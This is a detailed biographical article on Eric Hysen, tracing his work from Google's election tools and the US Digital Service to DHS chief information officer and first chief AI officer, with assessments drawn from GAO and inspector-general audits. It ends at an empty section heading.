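# Eric Hysen: from Google and the US Digital Service to first chief AI officer of Homeland Security

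## Google, the US Digital Service and the years before 2021

Eric Hysen is an American technologist who built election-information tools at Google, joined the US Digital Service in its first months and later became chief information officer (CIO) of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). He was CIO from 2021 to January 2025, responsible for the department's computer systems, technology spending and IT staff. From September 2023 he was also its first chief AI officer, a role that involves promoting the department's use of AI and overseeing the safeguards on it. DHS has about 260,000 employees in agencies called components. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) polices the borders, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) enforces immigration law inside the country, and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS)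 decides applications for visas, green cards and citizenship, and other components handle disaster relief and cybersecurity.

Many of the figures for Hysen's career before 2021 come from his own résumé from late 2020, which DHS released under a records request and which America First Legal, a conservative legal group, hosts online. His account of his government years can be checked against the work of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's internal watchdog. Both examined the main project he worked on.

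### PlateMate

Hysen graduated from Harvard in computer science in 2011. As students, he and his classmate Jon Noronha built PlateMate, which estimated the calories, fat, carbohydrates and protein in a meal from a photograph. In *PlateMate* (2011), Noronha, Hysen and colleagues wrote that people find food diaries tedious and tend to under-report what they eat, while dietitians are accurate but expensive. PlateMate instead used untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short paid tasks.

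The work ran in three stages. In the first, called Tag, two workers each drew boxes around the foods in the photograph. If their boxes differed much, three more workers voted on which set was better. In Identify, three workers in turn described the food in a box, each improving on the previous description. Two others then matched the description to entries in a nutrition database, and five more voted if those two disagreed. In Measure, five workers estimated the portion size, and the software threw out the outliers and averaged the rest.

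An early version asked workers to describe the food and search the database in one task. They would type a word like "chicken" and pick the first result. Hysen told the Harvard student newspaper that the results were "very bad because we asked workers to do two things at once" (Behlum, *Alumni Invent Calorie Count Tool*). Splitting the task fixed much of the problem.

The team tested PlateMate on 18 photographs of 36 foods whose calorie content they knew. Its estimates were off by 33.2% on average, or 198 calories a photograph. Three professional dietitians were off by 20.8%, 26.1% and 39.4%, averaging 28.7%, so PlateMate did better than one of them. The difference between PlateMate and the dietitians was not statistically significant, but 18 photographs are weak evidence that they are equally accurate. The same test also found no significant difference between PlateMate and Meal Snap, a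 commercial app with an average error of 53.9%. Better evidence of PlateMate's accuracy is that its estimates rose and fell with the true values, while Meal Snap's did not. An analysis cost $1.40 a photograph and took about an hour and a half.

### Election tools at Google

Hysen began working at Google while he was a student. By his own account, he was an intern from 2009 to 2011, a software engineer from 2011 to 2012 and a technical program manager from 2012 to 2014, in a group that built products for politics and elections.

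In the United States, a voter's polling place and ballot depend on their home address, and state and local election offices hold the official data. In 2008, election officials, Google and The Pew Charitable Trusts, a nonprofit, set up the Voting Information Project to bring those data together, according to Democracy Works' *Voting Information Project*. States supplied their records, and the project standardised and checked them before passing them to Google. In 2012, Google began to publish them through its Civic Information API, which let other people's websites and apps send in an address and get back the polling place and the contents of the ballot. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Election Tech Tuesday* lists the Democratic and Republican national committees among the organisations that built on the API. Google also put voting information into its search results.

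People used the tools more than 23 million times during the 2012 US elections. The résumé and Worth's *Eric Hysen*, a short profile from his Google years, both give this figure, and the profile credits it to his team. The number of voters was presumably lower, since the figure counts uses, and neither source explains how Google counted them. The scale is believable, though, because Pew put lookups through the API at about 31 million in the 2014 election cycle, including 8 million through a single partnership between Pew and an internet trade group. According to Worth, Hysen also managed similar services for more than 20 elections worldwide, including ones in Kenya, Mexico, Egypt, Germany and Australia.

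### From HealthCare.gov to the DHS Digital Service

In 2013 the federal health insurance website, HealthCare.gov, launched full of errors, and the Obama administration hired several Google engineers, including Mikey Dickerson, to help fix it. Ted Jou, who interviewed Hysen in 2025 for his high school's alumni, reports that Hysen met Dickerson in 2014 to recruit him to Google's civic products team, but Dickerson persuaded Hysen to leave Google for government instead.

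The job was at the US Digital Service (USDS), a White House team that Dickerson ran. It was founded in 2014 to bring software engineers and designers into federal agencies. USDS had seven people when Hysen arrived and more than 200 when he left the administration, according to his résumé. He first worked on immigration systems from the White House. In 2015 he created the DHS Digital Service, a branch inside the department, which he led until 2017. He describes it as an office of 35 engineers, product managers, designers, process engineers and policy experts, working on projects that together spent over $500 million a year.

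### Rebuilding the immigration system

The largest of these projects was the USCIS effort, under way since 2005, to replace its paper files. The agency handled 7.6 million applications and petitions in fiscal year 2015 and kept more than 20 million paper files, which cost over $300 million a year to ship, store and handle, according to DHS OIG's *USCIS Automation of Immigration Benefits Processing Remains Ineffective* (2016).

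Its original plan was typical of large government IT projects. In November 2008 USCIS hired IBM to design, build, test and run the whole system under a five-year contract worth about $500 million. The project used waterfall development, which means writing down every requirement, building everything and then releasing it. Setting the initial requirements took almost two years, and building the first release took another 14 months. The Electronic Immigration System (ELIS) opened in May 2012 and had to tie together 29 commercial software products. Hysen told Jou that contractors on such projects would promise to meet thousands of pages of requirements and have it all work perfectly, "and of course, it did not."

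USCIS then switched to agile development, in which teams build a small piece, try it with users, release it and revise. It replaced the single contractor with several, on six-month contracts that it could decline to renew, and took over integrating their work. It also restarted ELIS from scratch, with more open-source software and cloud computing. It planned a major release every four to six months and small ones continually. Hysen said the teams ended up delivering "every couple days or every few hours".

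Hysen and his USDS colleagues joined a rebuild that was already under way. In March 2012 the White House budget office reviewed the project and told USCIS to simplify the design, change its contracting and release more often. OIG dates the move to agile methods to May 2012 and the start of the new design to that September. GAO's *Immigration Benefits System* (2015) also dates the start of the change to March 2012, about two years before USDS existed. U.S. Digital Service's *Modernizing our Immigration System* (2017) lists among their contributions a tool that automatically validated the results of background checks, a new way to hire contract designers, and help with an internal reorganisation of USCIS around users' needs.

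### What the auditors found

OIG's audit, published in March 2016, found that after 11 years customers could file online for only two of about 90 types of benefit and service, and that ELIS handled less than 10% of the agency's workload. Cases took 112 days on average in May 2015, against a target of 65. ELIS lost cases, garbled names and sent green cards to old addresses that staff could not correct. The estimated cost of the program had risen from $536 million in 2007 to $3.1 billion, although much of the last billion came from counting 11 more years of running costs.

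Hysen wrote a letter in reply. According to FCW's *DHS OIG slams USCIS on immigration IT* (2016), he acknowledged the flaws but argued that the auditors had not taken into account how quickly the new ELIS was improving. OIG objected that the letter "falsely" described the audit as based on nine users, when its staff had met more than 60. The audit does give some of its findings as "six of nine" or "eight of nine" adjudicators, which may explain the number. Hysen was closer to the auditors on the remedies than USCIS was. The agency's director, Leon Rodriguez, rejected two of OIG's four recommendations and called the program a "turnaround story", as Nextgov's *DHS Calls Over-Cost Delayed Immigration Casework System a ‘Turnaround Story’* (2016) reported. Hysen's letter endorsed the areas OIG had picked out and said his team had been working on some of them for 18 months.

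He had a point about timing, and the OIG report is best read as a record of the conditions Hysen's office started with. The auditors finished their fieldwork in July 2015, in the first year of the DHS Digital Service, and they partly examined the old version of ELIS that USCIS was about to retire. ELIS was also improving during the audit period. Just after launch in March 2015, staff took nearly twice as long to replace a green card in ELIS as on paper, but by June the two methods took about the same time.

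GAO's findings cover more of his tenure and are harder to dismiss. Harris (2017), in *Immigration Benefits System*, told a House subcommittee that the program fully followed one of eight recommended practices for agile development, partly followed six, and did not follow the last, which was to define what the switch to agile was supposed to achieve. It had also released software without fully testing it. In September 2015, faulty code took ELIS down for about 15 hours. Two days later another failure affected nearly 5,000 cases, and staff had to abandon about 2,600 of them.

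The most serious setback came with naturalization, the process of becoming a citizen. USCIS moved the application form into ELIS in the spring of 2016 and moved it back to the old system four months later, in August. The program then missed its September deadline for citizenship applications, and in December DHS leaders ordered USCIS to stop planning and development for new lines of business. In January 2017 OIG took the unusual step of warning USCIS mid-audit not to restart naturalization in ELIS, MeriTalk reported. OIG repeated the advice to Congress in March. The full audit (DHS OIG, 2017), completed that November, found that ELIS had doubled naturalization processing times and increased the backlog by more than 60%, according to FedScoop.

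USCIS eventually got ELIS working. *Modernizing Our Immigration System*, a later account by the U.S. Digital Service, reports that ELIS was processing all newly filed naturalization applications and that every applicant could file online. By then Hysen had left the DHS Digital Service or was about to leave.

### Over 30% or over 70%?

Hysen has given two very different figures for the share of immigration applications that USCIS came to process digitally. In the résumé he wrote that it was over 30% in 2017, up from less than 10% in 2014. In the 2025 interview Jou quotes him as saying that it rose from less than 10% "to over 70% by the end of the Obama administration", which was January 2017.

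The other evidence favours the lower number. In Nextgov's *DHS Digital Service is Taking Paper Out of the Immigration Process* (2018), a member of the DHS Digital Service said the share was 5% in 2015 and 50% three years later, and that the team was still working towards 80%. A USCIS plan written under a 2020 Act of Congress put the share at 69%. So "over 70%" roughly describes the agency about four years after Obama left office. Hysen may have conflated two dates. Jou also prints the quotation with an ellipsis in the middle, which may have replaced a qualification. The résumé's 30% fits between the audited figure for 2015 and the one for 2018, but no auditor confirmed it.

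"Processed digitally" also covers paper forms that contractors scan on arrival. In one plan, USCIS reported processing 69% of its workload electronically but receiving only 34% of applications that way. In March 2017, customers could still apply online for only two of the 90 benefits and services, according to testimony summarised in a DHS OIG (2017) bulletin.

Digital processing also did not make the agency faster overall. By USCIS's own count, 34 of its 42 forms later took longer to process than in 2016, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *This Obama-Era Agency Is Trying to Speed Immigration Under Trump’s Nose*. Immigration policy had changed with the Trump administration, so the software may have had little to do with the slowdown. Still, the share of cases in a computer system is a poor measure of how long applicants wait.

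### Refugee admissions

The DHS Digital Service had a clearer success with refugees. For fiscal year 2016, President Obama raised the ceiling on refugee admissions from 70,000 to 85,000. DHS officers interviewed applicants abroad but could approve a case only with an ink stamp and only where the paper file was. The U.S. Digital Service's *Reducing Inefficiency in the Refugee Admission Process* notes that officers finalised 57% of cases on a different day from the interview, and that the stamp further delayed many of these.

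USDS helped DHS and the State Department add a digital approval to the database that tracked the cases. This removed a delay of two to eight weeks for thousands of refugees' cases, according to U.S. Digital Service's *High Priority Projects*. An internal notice, USCIS's *Registration for Classification as a Refugee, Form I-590, Digital Approval Notification*, dates the first use to June 24, 2016, and limits it to "select" applications. The fiscal year ended on September 30, so the digital approval could have helped for only about 14 weeks of the push to reach 85,000. Hysen's résumé credits the redesign more broadly to data analytics, predictive modeling and process engineering, but gives no measured effect for any of them.

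### The FLASH contract

Hysen's office also worked on how DHS buys software, but the department's most ambitious attempt in this area failed. Flexible Agile Support for the Homeland, or FLASH, was a $1.54 billion arrangement to pre-approve small companies so that any part of DHS could hire them quickly for agile work. It drew on a playbook of good practice written by USDS. Bidders submitted three-minute videos about how they worked, and DHS relied little on written proposals. Edwards (2016), in *13 Small Businesses Land Spots on $1.54B DHS Agile Devt Support Contract*, reported 114 bids and 13 winners.

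Losing bidders filed protests. DHS dropped two of the 13 winners in March 2017, and in May it told GAO, which rules on such disputes, that it would cancel the whole FLASH contract, according to Nextgov's *What Went Wrong with DHS' Agile Contract?* (2017). FCW's *Vendors* (2017) reported that DHS lawyers admitted to "significant errors and missteps in the procurement process". Eight of the 11 remaining companies nevertheless wrote to DHS's chief procurement officer, Soraya Correa, to thank the department for trying. Hysen's résumé mentions directing teams in "procurement reform" but not FLASH, so it is unclear how much responsibility he had for the idea or its failure.

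### 2017 to 2020

Hysen left government in 2017 for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. According to his résumé, he was director of operations for its policy and advocacy work, with a staff of 70 and an annual budget of over $250 million. He helped develop its strategy on immigration reform and oversaw a restructuring of FWD.us, an Initiative-funded advocacy group for immigration and criminal justice reform.

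Hysen held several shorter posts in 2020. He helped launch California's Office of Digital Innovation, which was meant to improve state services through better design and technology. By his account, he also directed the response to technical and operational problems in the state's unemployment insurance during the COVID-19 pandemic. As a senior fellow at the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonprofit, he led a project with the Penn Biden Center on rebuilding the refugee program he had worked on at DHS. He then joined the Biden transition team to plan how the new administration would use technology to carry out its policies. He returned to DHS as CIO on February 1, 2021, according to his official CIO Council biography, *Eric Hysen*.

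## Chief information officer of Homeland Security, 2021–2025

Hysen became CIO in February 2021, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. His CIO Council biography gives the date as February 1, but the appointment may have come later. Federal News Network reported at the time that he had returned that day as a senior adviser in the CIO's office, a role a DHS spokesperson confirmed, and that the White House was likely to appoint him CIO in the coming weeks. He replaced Karen Evans, who had held the post since May 2020 and left with the Trump administration on January 20. For part of his tenure Hysen was also acting deputy under secretary for management, which put him in charge of the department's business and support functions.

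### The CIO's power over the components

DHS had an IT budget of $7.3 billion in the year Hysen arrived. According to GAO's *Information Technology* (2023), the department expected to spend about $10.1 billion in fiscal year 2023, including about $8.8 billion to run and maintain existing systems. Hysen told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that DHS had "over 5,000" IT professionals, but his speaker biography for a 2025 conference says he oversaw more than 10,000 IT staff. The larger number may include contractors.

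Most of this money and staff were in the components, which have their own CIOs and run their own systems. In the U.S. Senate's *Securing the Nation* (2023), the transcript of that subcommittee's May 2023 hearing, Hysen explained that under the Federal IT Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA), the components' CIOs reported both to him and to the heads of their own agencies. He had the most influence through the annual budget request. His office checked every IT proposal against his priorities, and he was setting up a process that gave him final approval. When the subcommittee's chair, Maggie Hassan, asked whether he needed more authority, he replied that FITARA gave CIOs enough and that he was working on using it fully.

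GAO later found gaps in how DHS used that authority. FITARA requires a yearly review of the department's whole IT portfolio and special reviews of its high-risk projects. In July 2025, GAO still had four open recommendations asking the DHS CIO to carry out these reviews as the law prescribes.

Hassan also pressed Hysen about the department-wide plan for replacing old systems that she had requested from DHS in 2020 and again in 2022 but still had not received. Hysen said a new IT strategic plan was nearly ready, but that the budget request was in effect the modernisation plan because it showed where the money would go. An annual budget request is a poor substitute for a modernisation plan, however, when many of the projects run for five years or more. DHS later published the strategic plan, which covers fiscal years 2024 to 2028.

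### Replacing paper files at the border

Replacing paper files for people stopped at the Mexican border is the project that best shows what a department's CIO can do. Border Patrol, part of CBP, recorded more than 1.6 million encounters there in fiscal year 2021. It holds people briefly and passes many of the adults and families to ICE, which decides whether to detain or release them.

*DHS Technology Systems Do Not Effectively Support Migrant Tracking*, a 2022 report by the DHS Office of Inspector General, describes how Border Patrol used paper files to hand migrants' cases to ICE. Border Patrol agents entered interview notes, identity documents, biometrics and criminal-history checks into a system called e3. But e3 could not send the whole case to the ICE officers who had to decide on it, so those officers relied on a paper "A-file". At some stations, agents drove the file and the migrant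 to ICE together. If ICE found a mistake, the agents drove back to the station with the migrant, corrected e3 and made the trip again. ICE officials said it could take up to 11 hours to get the information for one decision. One station sorted its files by priority in a tower of folders, and others tracked buses and flights on whiteboards.

In April 2021 ICE began piloting the Case Acceptance System. When Border Patrol finished processing someone, the system sent the information to ICE and alerted its officers, who could review the file on screen. The auditors watched agents process one migrant every 10 minutes, compared with an average of more than seven hours for a manual transfer. The pilot covered four of the border's nine sectors in November 2021, and DHS reported that it had reached all nine by February 2022. That spring Hysen told Federal News Network that agents were signing almost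 three-quarters of ordinary immigration cases digitally, and that ICE was receiving and reviewing almost three-quarters of those digitally, which works out to a little over half of all such cases.

This work began before Hysen returned. CBP had started building the data-sharing portal behind it in fiscal year 2020, and the ICE pilot opened two months after his return. His main contribution was to make the components work on it together. CBP, ICE and USCIS each wanted to apply separately to the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for replacing old government systems. Hysen and the department's acting finance chief, Stacy Marcott, made them submit one proposal, which won $50 million. None of the money had arrived by the spring 2022 interview, so it cannot have paid for the initial rollout to the nine sectors. It supported later work, including digital A-files. The fund's record, *Southwest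 Border Technology Integration Program*, lists no delay or cost overrun.

Handovers became faster, but the data was still bad. The auditors checked the files of 63 unaccompanied children. According to the arrest forms, agents had caught 16 of them with relatives, but had not linked them to any family in e3. The health department, which places such children in shelters, needs that link to keep relatives together. The auditors blamed much of the trouble on components funding and building their systems separately. DHS accepted all eight of their recommendations, two of which were for Hysen. He was to keep looking for manual steps that software could replace and to write a policy on sharing information between agencies. OIG has since closed the recommendation on manual steps.

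### The claim of a million hours

Hysen told Jou in 2025 that the border work had saved "over a million hours" that agents would have spent on paperwork. In the 2023 Senate hearing, he had claimed larger savings, of "millions of hours in transfer time", from the Case Acceptance System alone.

The Technology Modernization Fund's *How DHS Is Replacing Paper at the Border and Improving Coordination* is the closest thing to a published basis for the savings Hysen described. It reports that, through January 2025, the program saved 62,500 officer workdays through mobile intake and 278 years of processing time between CBP and ICE. At eight hours a day, the workdays equal 500,000 hours. If the 278 years are working years of 2,080 hours, they add about 578,000 hours, for a total of just over a million, which matches what Hysen told Jou. If they are calendar years, they alone equal about 2.4 million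 hours, which is closer to what he told the Senate. The page does not specify which kind of year it uses or explain how the savings were measured.

An hour cut from a transfer is not always an hour of an agent's work, since some of the seven hours was presumably time that a file or a person spent waiting. Border Patrol transferred about 305,000 adults and family members to ICE in fiscal year 2021. At seven hours each, manual transfers would have taken over two million hours that year, so "millions of hours in transfer time" is plausible. The claim about agents' own time is also plausible, but it rests on figures from the fund that paid for the project. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) found 11 projects with realised cost savings, none of them at DHS, but it did not measure hours, so it does not settle the claim about agents' time.

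The change was also incomplete, with CBP and ICE creating 44% of their immigration files electronically over the life of the effort. Senator James Lankford, who had visited the Arizona border the week before the 2023 hearing, said the technology was much better than before but that armed officers were still entering the data.

### Customer service and paperwork

Hysen's other main project was to cut the time people spend on the department's forms, which DHS put at 190 million hours a year. In spring 2022 he signed a challenge to the department's components to remove 20 million of those hours by mid-2023, and they met it at the end of May 2023, according to Government Executive's *Inside DHS’ quest to streamline customer experience and ease public burden* (2023).

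Most of the changes were simple. TSA let transport workers renew their security credentials online instead of in person. CBP filled in data it already held, which cut one filing for importers and other traders from three hours to five minutes. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) replaced the old software that fire departments used to report incidents, saving 2.81 million hours, about a seventh of the total.

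Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, agencies calculate these hours by estimating how long each form takes and how many people fill it in, and the White House budget office reviews their figures. The 20 million figure therefore depends on the accuracy of the components' estimates. Still, it is a cut of more than 10%, and Hysen said the department's total had never gone down before.

He also made customer service a permanent part of the CIO's office. DHS hired 25 designers and product managers from about 1,000 applicants, and they became the core of a new customer experience directorate that reported to him. Hysen said it would "live or die" on whether the components built up similar teams.

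### The shortage of cybersecurity workers

On June 26, 2024, Hysen testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security about hiring. He said DHS had over 8,000 cybersecurity staff and nearly 2,000 vacancies (Hysen, 2024, *Finding 500,000*). Much of his statement covered the Cybersecurity Talent Management System, a separate personnel system that the department's human resources office had launched in November 2021. It let DHS approach people who were not looking for a job, assess their skills, keep a pool of approved candidates, and pay closer to market rates than ordinary federal salaries did.

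By May 2024 the system had drawn nearly 25,000 applications and produced more than 345 initial job offers, but only 189 people had started work, fewer than one for every 100 applications and less than a tenth of the number of vacancies. Hysen conceded that DHS had taken too long to launch the system and that early hiring had missed its targets. Security clearances also slowed hiring.

He nevertheless called the latest figures "exponential growth", though hiring had sped up only slightly. A year earlier he had told the Senate that the system had brought in over 100 people in its first 18 months, so it added fewer than 90 in the following year. He also reported that 94% of recruits stayed for two years, compared with an average of 80% in the technology industry. Few recruits could have been there that long by mid-2024, and Hysen said DHS needed more data.

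Some of his other security work produced results sooner. In the department's first "bug bounty", a program that pays outside researchers to find flaws, 450 researchers found 122 vulnerabilities in under two months, 27 of them critical. DHS paid them just over $125,000.

### HART and the finance systems

The two projects that most worried GAO began before Hysen's tenure. Homeland Advanced Recognition Technology, or HART, is meant to replace the department's central database of fingerprints, faces and other biometrics, which holds records on more than 290 million people and handles about 365,000 searches a day. DHS started HART in 2016. By 2020 it had exceeded its approved limits, which DHS blamed on an overly complex design and disagreements with the contractors. In June 2021, a few months after Hysen arrived, GAO reported that HART was well behind schedule and over its estimated cost.

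The department replied two years later and largely admitted the problems. In their joint written testimony, *Securing the Nation* (Hysen, Armstrong and Oshinnaiye, 2023), Hysen and the CIOs of FEMA and TSA conceded that HART had followed "nearly every tenet" of the old waterfall approach. They blamed poor requirements and inflexible contracting. DHS had approved a redesign in smaller steps early in 2023, and they expected it to bring HART into initial use within two years.

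GAO then published nine more recommendations on HART, and all nine were still open in July 2025. Two were for reliable cost and schedule estimates, and the other seven concerned privacy and data sharing. GAO wanted, for example, a full account of whose data HART would store and which partners would receive it. It addressed the recommendations to the biometrics office, which ran HART, and the department's privacy office, not to the CIO. Hysen inherited HART's delays, but four years after he arrived, HART still lacked a cost estimate that GAO considered reliable.

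His office was more directly involved in the trouble with finance systems. In December 2021, during its third attempt to modernise them, DHS rolled out new software to the Coast Guard that ran badly and suffered outages. The program dated from 2017 and belonged to the chief financial officer, but this failure happened while Hysen was CIO. According to the joint testimony, the CIO's office began to work on the program "in earnest" only after the rollout went wrong.

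GAO also recorded some successes in these years. In 2019 it had ranked one unnamed DHS system among the ten most critical old systems in the federal government and faulted the department's plan to replace it. DHS supplied a complete plan in February 2022. Kevin Walsh, who led GAO's work on the subject, told the Senate that DHS was acting on recommendations at an above-average rate and had halted projects that were going badly.

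### The 43 open recommendations

Six months after Hysen left, GAO sent his successor a list of 43 open recommendations that needed a CIO's attention. GAO's *Chief Information Officer Open Recommendations* (2025) marks seven as priorities: three on the finance systems, two on the Coast Guard's networks and industrial control equipment, one on HART's schedule, and one on a faulty system for tracking guards at federal buildings.

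The list is a poor measure of Hysen's own performance. Fifteen of the 43 items are relevant to the components' CIOs, and many others are for offices he did not run. Judging by GAO's report numbers, six date from before he took office, 30 from fiscal years 2022 to 2024, and seven from fiscal year 2025, when he was in post for less than four months. A problem may also have begun well before GAO raised it, as happened with HART.

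Nine recommendations name the department's CIO as the person who should act, and these are a fairer test. They are the four on FITARA reviews, two on contracts with cloud providers, the one on the guard-tracking system, and two from a 2020 report on setting requirements for training senior officials and program staff in agile development. Hysen had promoted agile methods at DHS since 2014 and told the Senate they were now the norm there, but both training recommendations were still open when he left.

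## The department's first chief AI officer, 2023–2025

In April 2023, Secretary of Homeland Security Alejandro Mayorkas created an AI Task Force and chose Hysen and Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology, to chair it. On September 14, Mayorkas made Hysen the department's chief AI officer. He was the first at DHS, though some outlets wrongly called him the first in the whole federal government. He remained CIO, and that autumn he said he was spending about half his time on AI, according to Federal News Network's *DHS to lean further into AI with generative pilots*.

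On the day of his appointment, Hysen testified to a House Oversight subcommittee, mostly about AI that DHS already used. His written statement, *How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (Hysen, 2023), describes a car approaching the San Ysidro border crossing in San Diego, where officers have less than a minute to assess each vehicle. A machine-learning model flagged a suspicious pattern in the car's past crossings, and officers found over 75 kilograms of drugs in the car. Referrals from CBP's models had led to 240 seizures so far that year. Hysen did not give the total number of referrals, so readers cannot tell from this figure how often the models flagged innocent drivers.

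### The rules

Mayorkas signed the department's foundational AI policy, Policy Statement 139-06, in August 2023. Congress had required the policy in that year's defence authorisation act. According to HSToday, the policy let DHS use AI only where this was lawful and improved "mission effectiveness". It prohibited AI-supported decisions based on "inappropriate consideration" of race, religion, nationality and other traits. It also banned AI use for "improper systemic, indiscriminate, or large-scale" surveillance, which left room to argue about what was improper. A working group that included Hysen was to help develop lasting rules, and a formal directive was due within 12 months.

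A more specific policy, Directive 026-11 on face recognition, followed in September. It required DHS to test all its face-recognition systems for bias, review the existing ones and retest them periodically. Officers could not use a match as the sole basis for enforcement action. US citizens could opt out of certain uses outside law enforcement. As CIO, Hysen approved new uses with the head of the component concerned. In urgent cases he could approve one provisionally for 30 days.

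DHS also prepared guidance on commercial generative AI. Hysen told the subcommittee that the guidance would let employees use these products with "open-source", or publicly available, information. He later said the policy would cover staff training, what information people could enter and how they should review the output. By January 2025 the approved products included ChatGPT, Claude and Grammarly, according to CDO Magazine's *Workforce Readiness for GenAI Is Crucial* (2025). By then DHS had also launched an internal chatbot, DHSChat, for about 19,000 headquarters employees and some pilot users in its components.

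The formal directive, 139-08, replaced 139-06 in January 2025, about five months late and days before the Biden administration ended. According to FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance*, the directive barred staff from relying on AI output alone to take enforcement action or deny someone a government benefit. It added emotional state and predictions of future behaviour to the factors that AI-supported decisions could not improperly consider. It also barred staff from sharing data or AI outputs with outsiders for unlawful uses, and set procedures for buying and testing AI and reporting incidents. CDO Magazine reported that the directive, unlike the public list of AI uses, covered the department's intelligence units and national security systems.

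### Face matching at airport security

In his testimony, Hysen gave Touchless PreCheck as an example of how testing and opting out should work. TSA and Delta Air Lines had begun to offer this optional face-matching service at Detroit's airport and then at Atlanta's. Hysen had tried it in Detroit, where he checked his bag, passed security and boarded without showing an ID or boarding pass.

A passenger opts in through Delta's app. At the checkpoint, a camera takes the passenger's photograph, and software turns it into a template, a numerical description of the face. The software compares this template with others made from pictures that passengers have already given the government, such as passport photographs. Anyone who changes their mind can have an officer check their ID instead.

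Hysen said TSA's matching algorithm had been "thoroughly tested" for effectiveness and demographic bias, and that face matching verified identity better than the human eye. He gave no error rates for either claim. PreCheck is an easy case, because passengers volunteer and can choose an ordinary ID check instead. The directive's right to opt out did not cover law enforcement, where a wrong match can do much more harm. The inspector general later raised concerns about the department's reviews of face recognition, which Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts* described as inadequate.

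### Hysen's views on governing AI

Hysen told the subcommittee that DHS should govern AI as an extension of its IT management and involve its privacy and civil rights offices. At a conference in March 2024, he explained that he expected the share of software that involves AI to "approach 100 percent", MeriTalk reported, so an agency could not "just create a head of AI in isolation". The agency also needed good data management, design and customer service. He said the most important qualification for a chief AI officer was a deep understanding of the agency's operations as well as the technology.

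At the same conference he said that privacy, civil rights and transparency had to be part of every stage of the work. He admitted that this would be hard at DHS. The openness needed to win public trust in AI often clashed with the habits of law enforcement and security agencies, a conflict he called a "big cultural challenge", according to FedScoop's *AI transparency creates ‘big cultural challenge’ for parts of DHS*.

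Hysen also argued that getting better at using AI itself would help DHS support AI safety across the country. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI had given the department several national tasks, including assessing AI's risks to critical infrastructure and running an advisory board on AI safety and security. Hysen said that government had adopted earlier technologies, such as personal computers and the cloud, by following practices industry had already worked out, but that government and industry were learning about AI together. His argument is plausible for buying, testing and overseeing AI, but weaker for keeping AI from helping people make weapons of mass destruction, another of the order's concerns, because an agency learns little about that from running office chatbots well.

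### Three pilots and the AI Corps

In March 2024, DHS published its first AI roadmap and announced three generative AI pilots. The department worked with Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects*. Chris Kraft, its deputy chief technology officer for AI, described the pilots to CDO Magazine.

At Homeland Security Investigations, the branch of ICE that handles crimes such as drug smuggling and child exploitation, staff loaded millions of investigation records into a database searchable by meaning as well as exact words. Investigators asked it questions and received summaries of the relevant records. At FEMA, a tool was meant to draft hazard mitigation plans, which set out how a community will reduce the damage from disasters. Communities need these plans to obtain certain funding, but they can run to hundreds of pages, and small communities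 often cannot afford to write them. USCIS built a chatbot that played a refugee or asylum seeker so that officers could practise interviews.

DHS announced in October 2024 that all three tests had succeeded, according to FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order*. The most concrete result Kraft mentioned was that the investigators' searches had found connections such as names used on the dark web. In January 2025 the department published a playbook for other public agencies based on its experience. Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* (2025) lists its seven lessons, which include winning over senior leaders, checking existing technical tools before deployment, and continuing to measure results. The pilots showed that DHS could build such tools, but neither Kraft's interview nor DHS's announcement of the playbook (2025) gave figures for accuracy,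 time saved or how much officers learned.

The department also needed people to build its AI tools. In February 2024, Mayorkas and Hysen went to Mountain View, California, to start recruiting 50 specialists for a new AI Corps. DHS (2024) announced the first 10 that June, including a former YouTube product manager who had worked on election misinformation and a former chief technology officer of the US Naval Observatory. The corps's director, Michael Boyce, who had helped write the part of Biden's executive order on the government's own use of generative AI, said it would become the largest civilian AI team in the federal government. In January 2025, Kraft still described this as yet to happen.

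### From 21 listed uses to 158

Since 2022, DHS has published an inventory of its AI uses, as an executive order from the first Trump administration requires. The first edition listed 21 uses. Hysen cited 41 in his September 2023 testimony, and the number had reached 50 by November. The department's final figure for 2023 was 67. In December 2024 it reported 158 active uses.

Much of the increase came from better reporting. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), DHS components submitted 79 possible uses for the first inventory, and headquarters staff cut the list to 21, removing some because they were sensitive or purely for research. So the department probably had far more AI in 2022 than it disclosed.

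Hysen described how the department's AI inventory had changed by 2024 in a post on its website, *AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024). The White House budget office had told agencies to report more uses of AI, in more detail, and the department's AI governance board had ordered staff to disclose as many as possible. Staff reviewed sensitive uses that DHS had previously kept off the list and searched for others that earlier inventories had missed.

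Other changes shortened the list, as staff merged similar entries and stopped counting tools that were not AI and ideas that DHS had never put into practice. The old total of 67 included some of these, and the new total of 158 covered only active uses, so the two are not directly comparable. Some of the growth was real, since DHSChat and the pilots were new, but Hysen did not say how much.

The inventory still left out intelligence units, national security systems and most research. It did include inactive uses, which is why the counts for each component in DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2024) add up to 197. CBP accounted for 75 of them.

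GAO also found that the list was unreliable. It examined the two cybersecurity uses in the 2022 edition, both part of a system for sharing information about online threats. One scored how confident users could be in a report. Staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the component that ran it, told GAO in July 2023 that the scoring was not AI, but it was still on the list that November. Headquarters officials replied that the scoring met the executive order's broad definition of AI.

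The other use was a tool that searched threat reports for personal information so that analysts could remove it. GAO compared the agency's management of the tool with 11 recommended practices and found that the agency fully followed four, partly followed five, and did not follow two. Those two were documenting the sources of the data used to develop the tool and checking that the data was reliable.

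GAO attributed the inventory error to headquarters staff relying on the components and on the department's existing IT reviews to keep the inventory accurate. Those reviews did not check whether a system was AI. Hysen's idea of governing AI through IT management can still work, but IT reviews have to include questions written for AI. DHS agreed to all eight of GAO's recommendations and, according to GAO, had carried them out by January 2025. The department's new inventory guidance made a named official in each component responsible for accuracy.

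### The dispute over immigration enforcement

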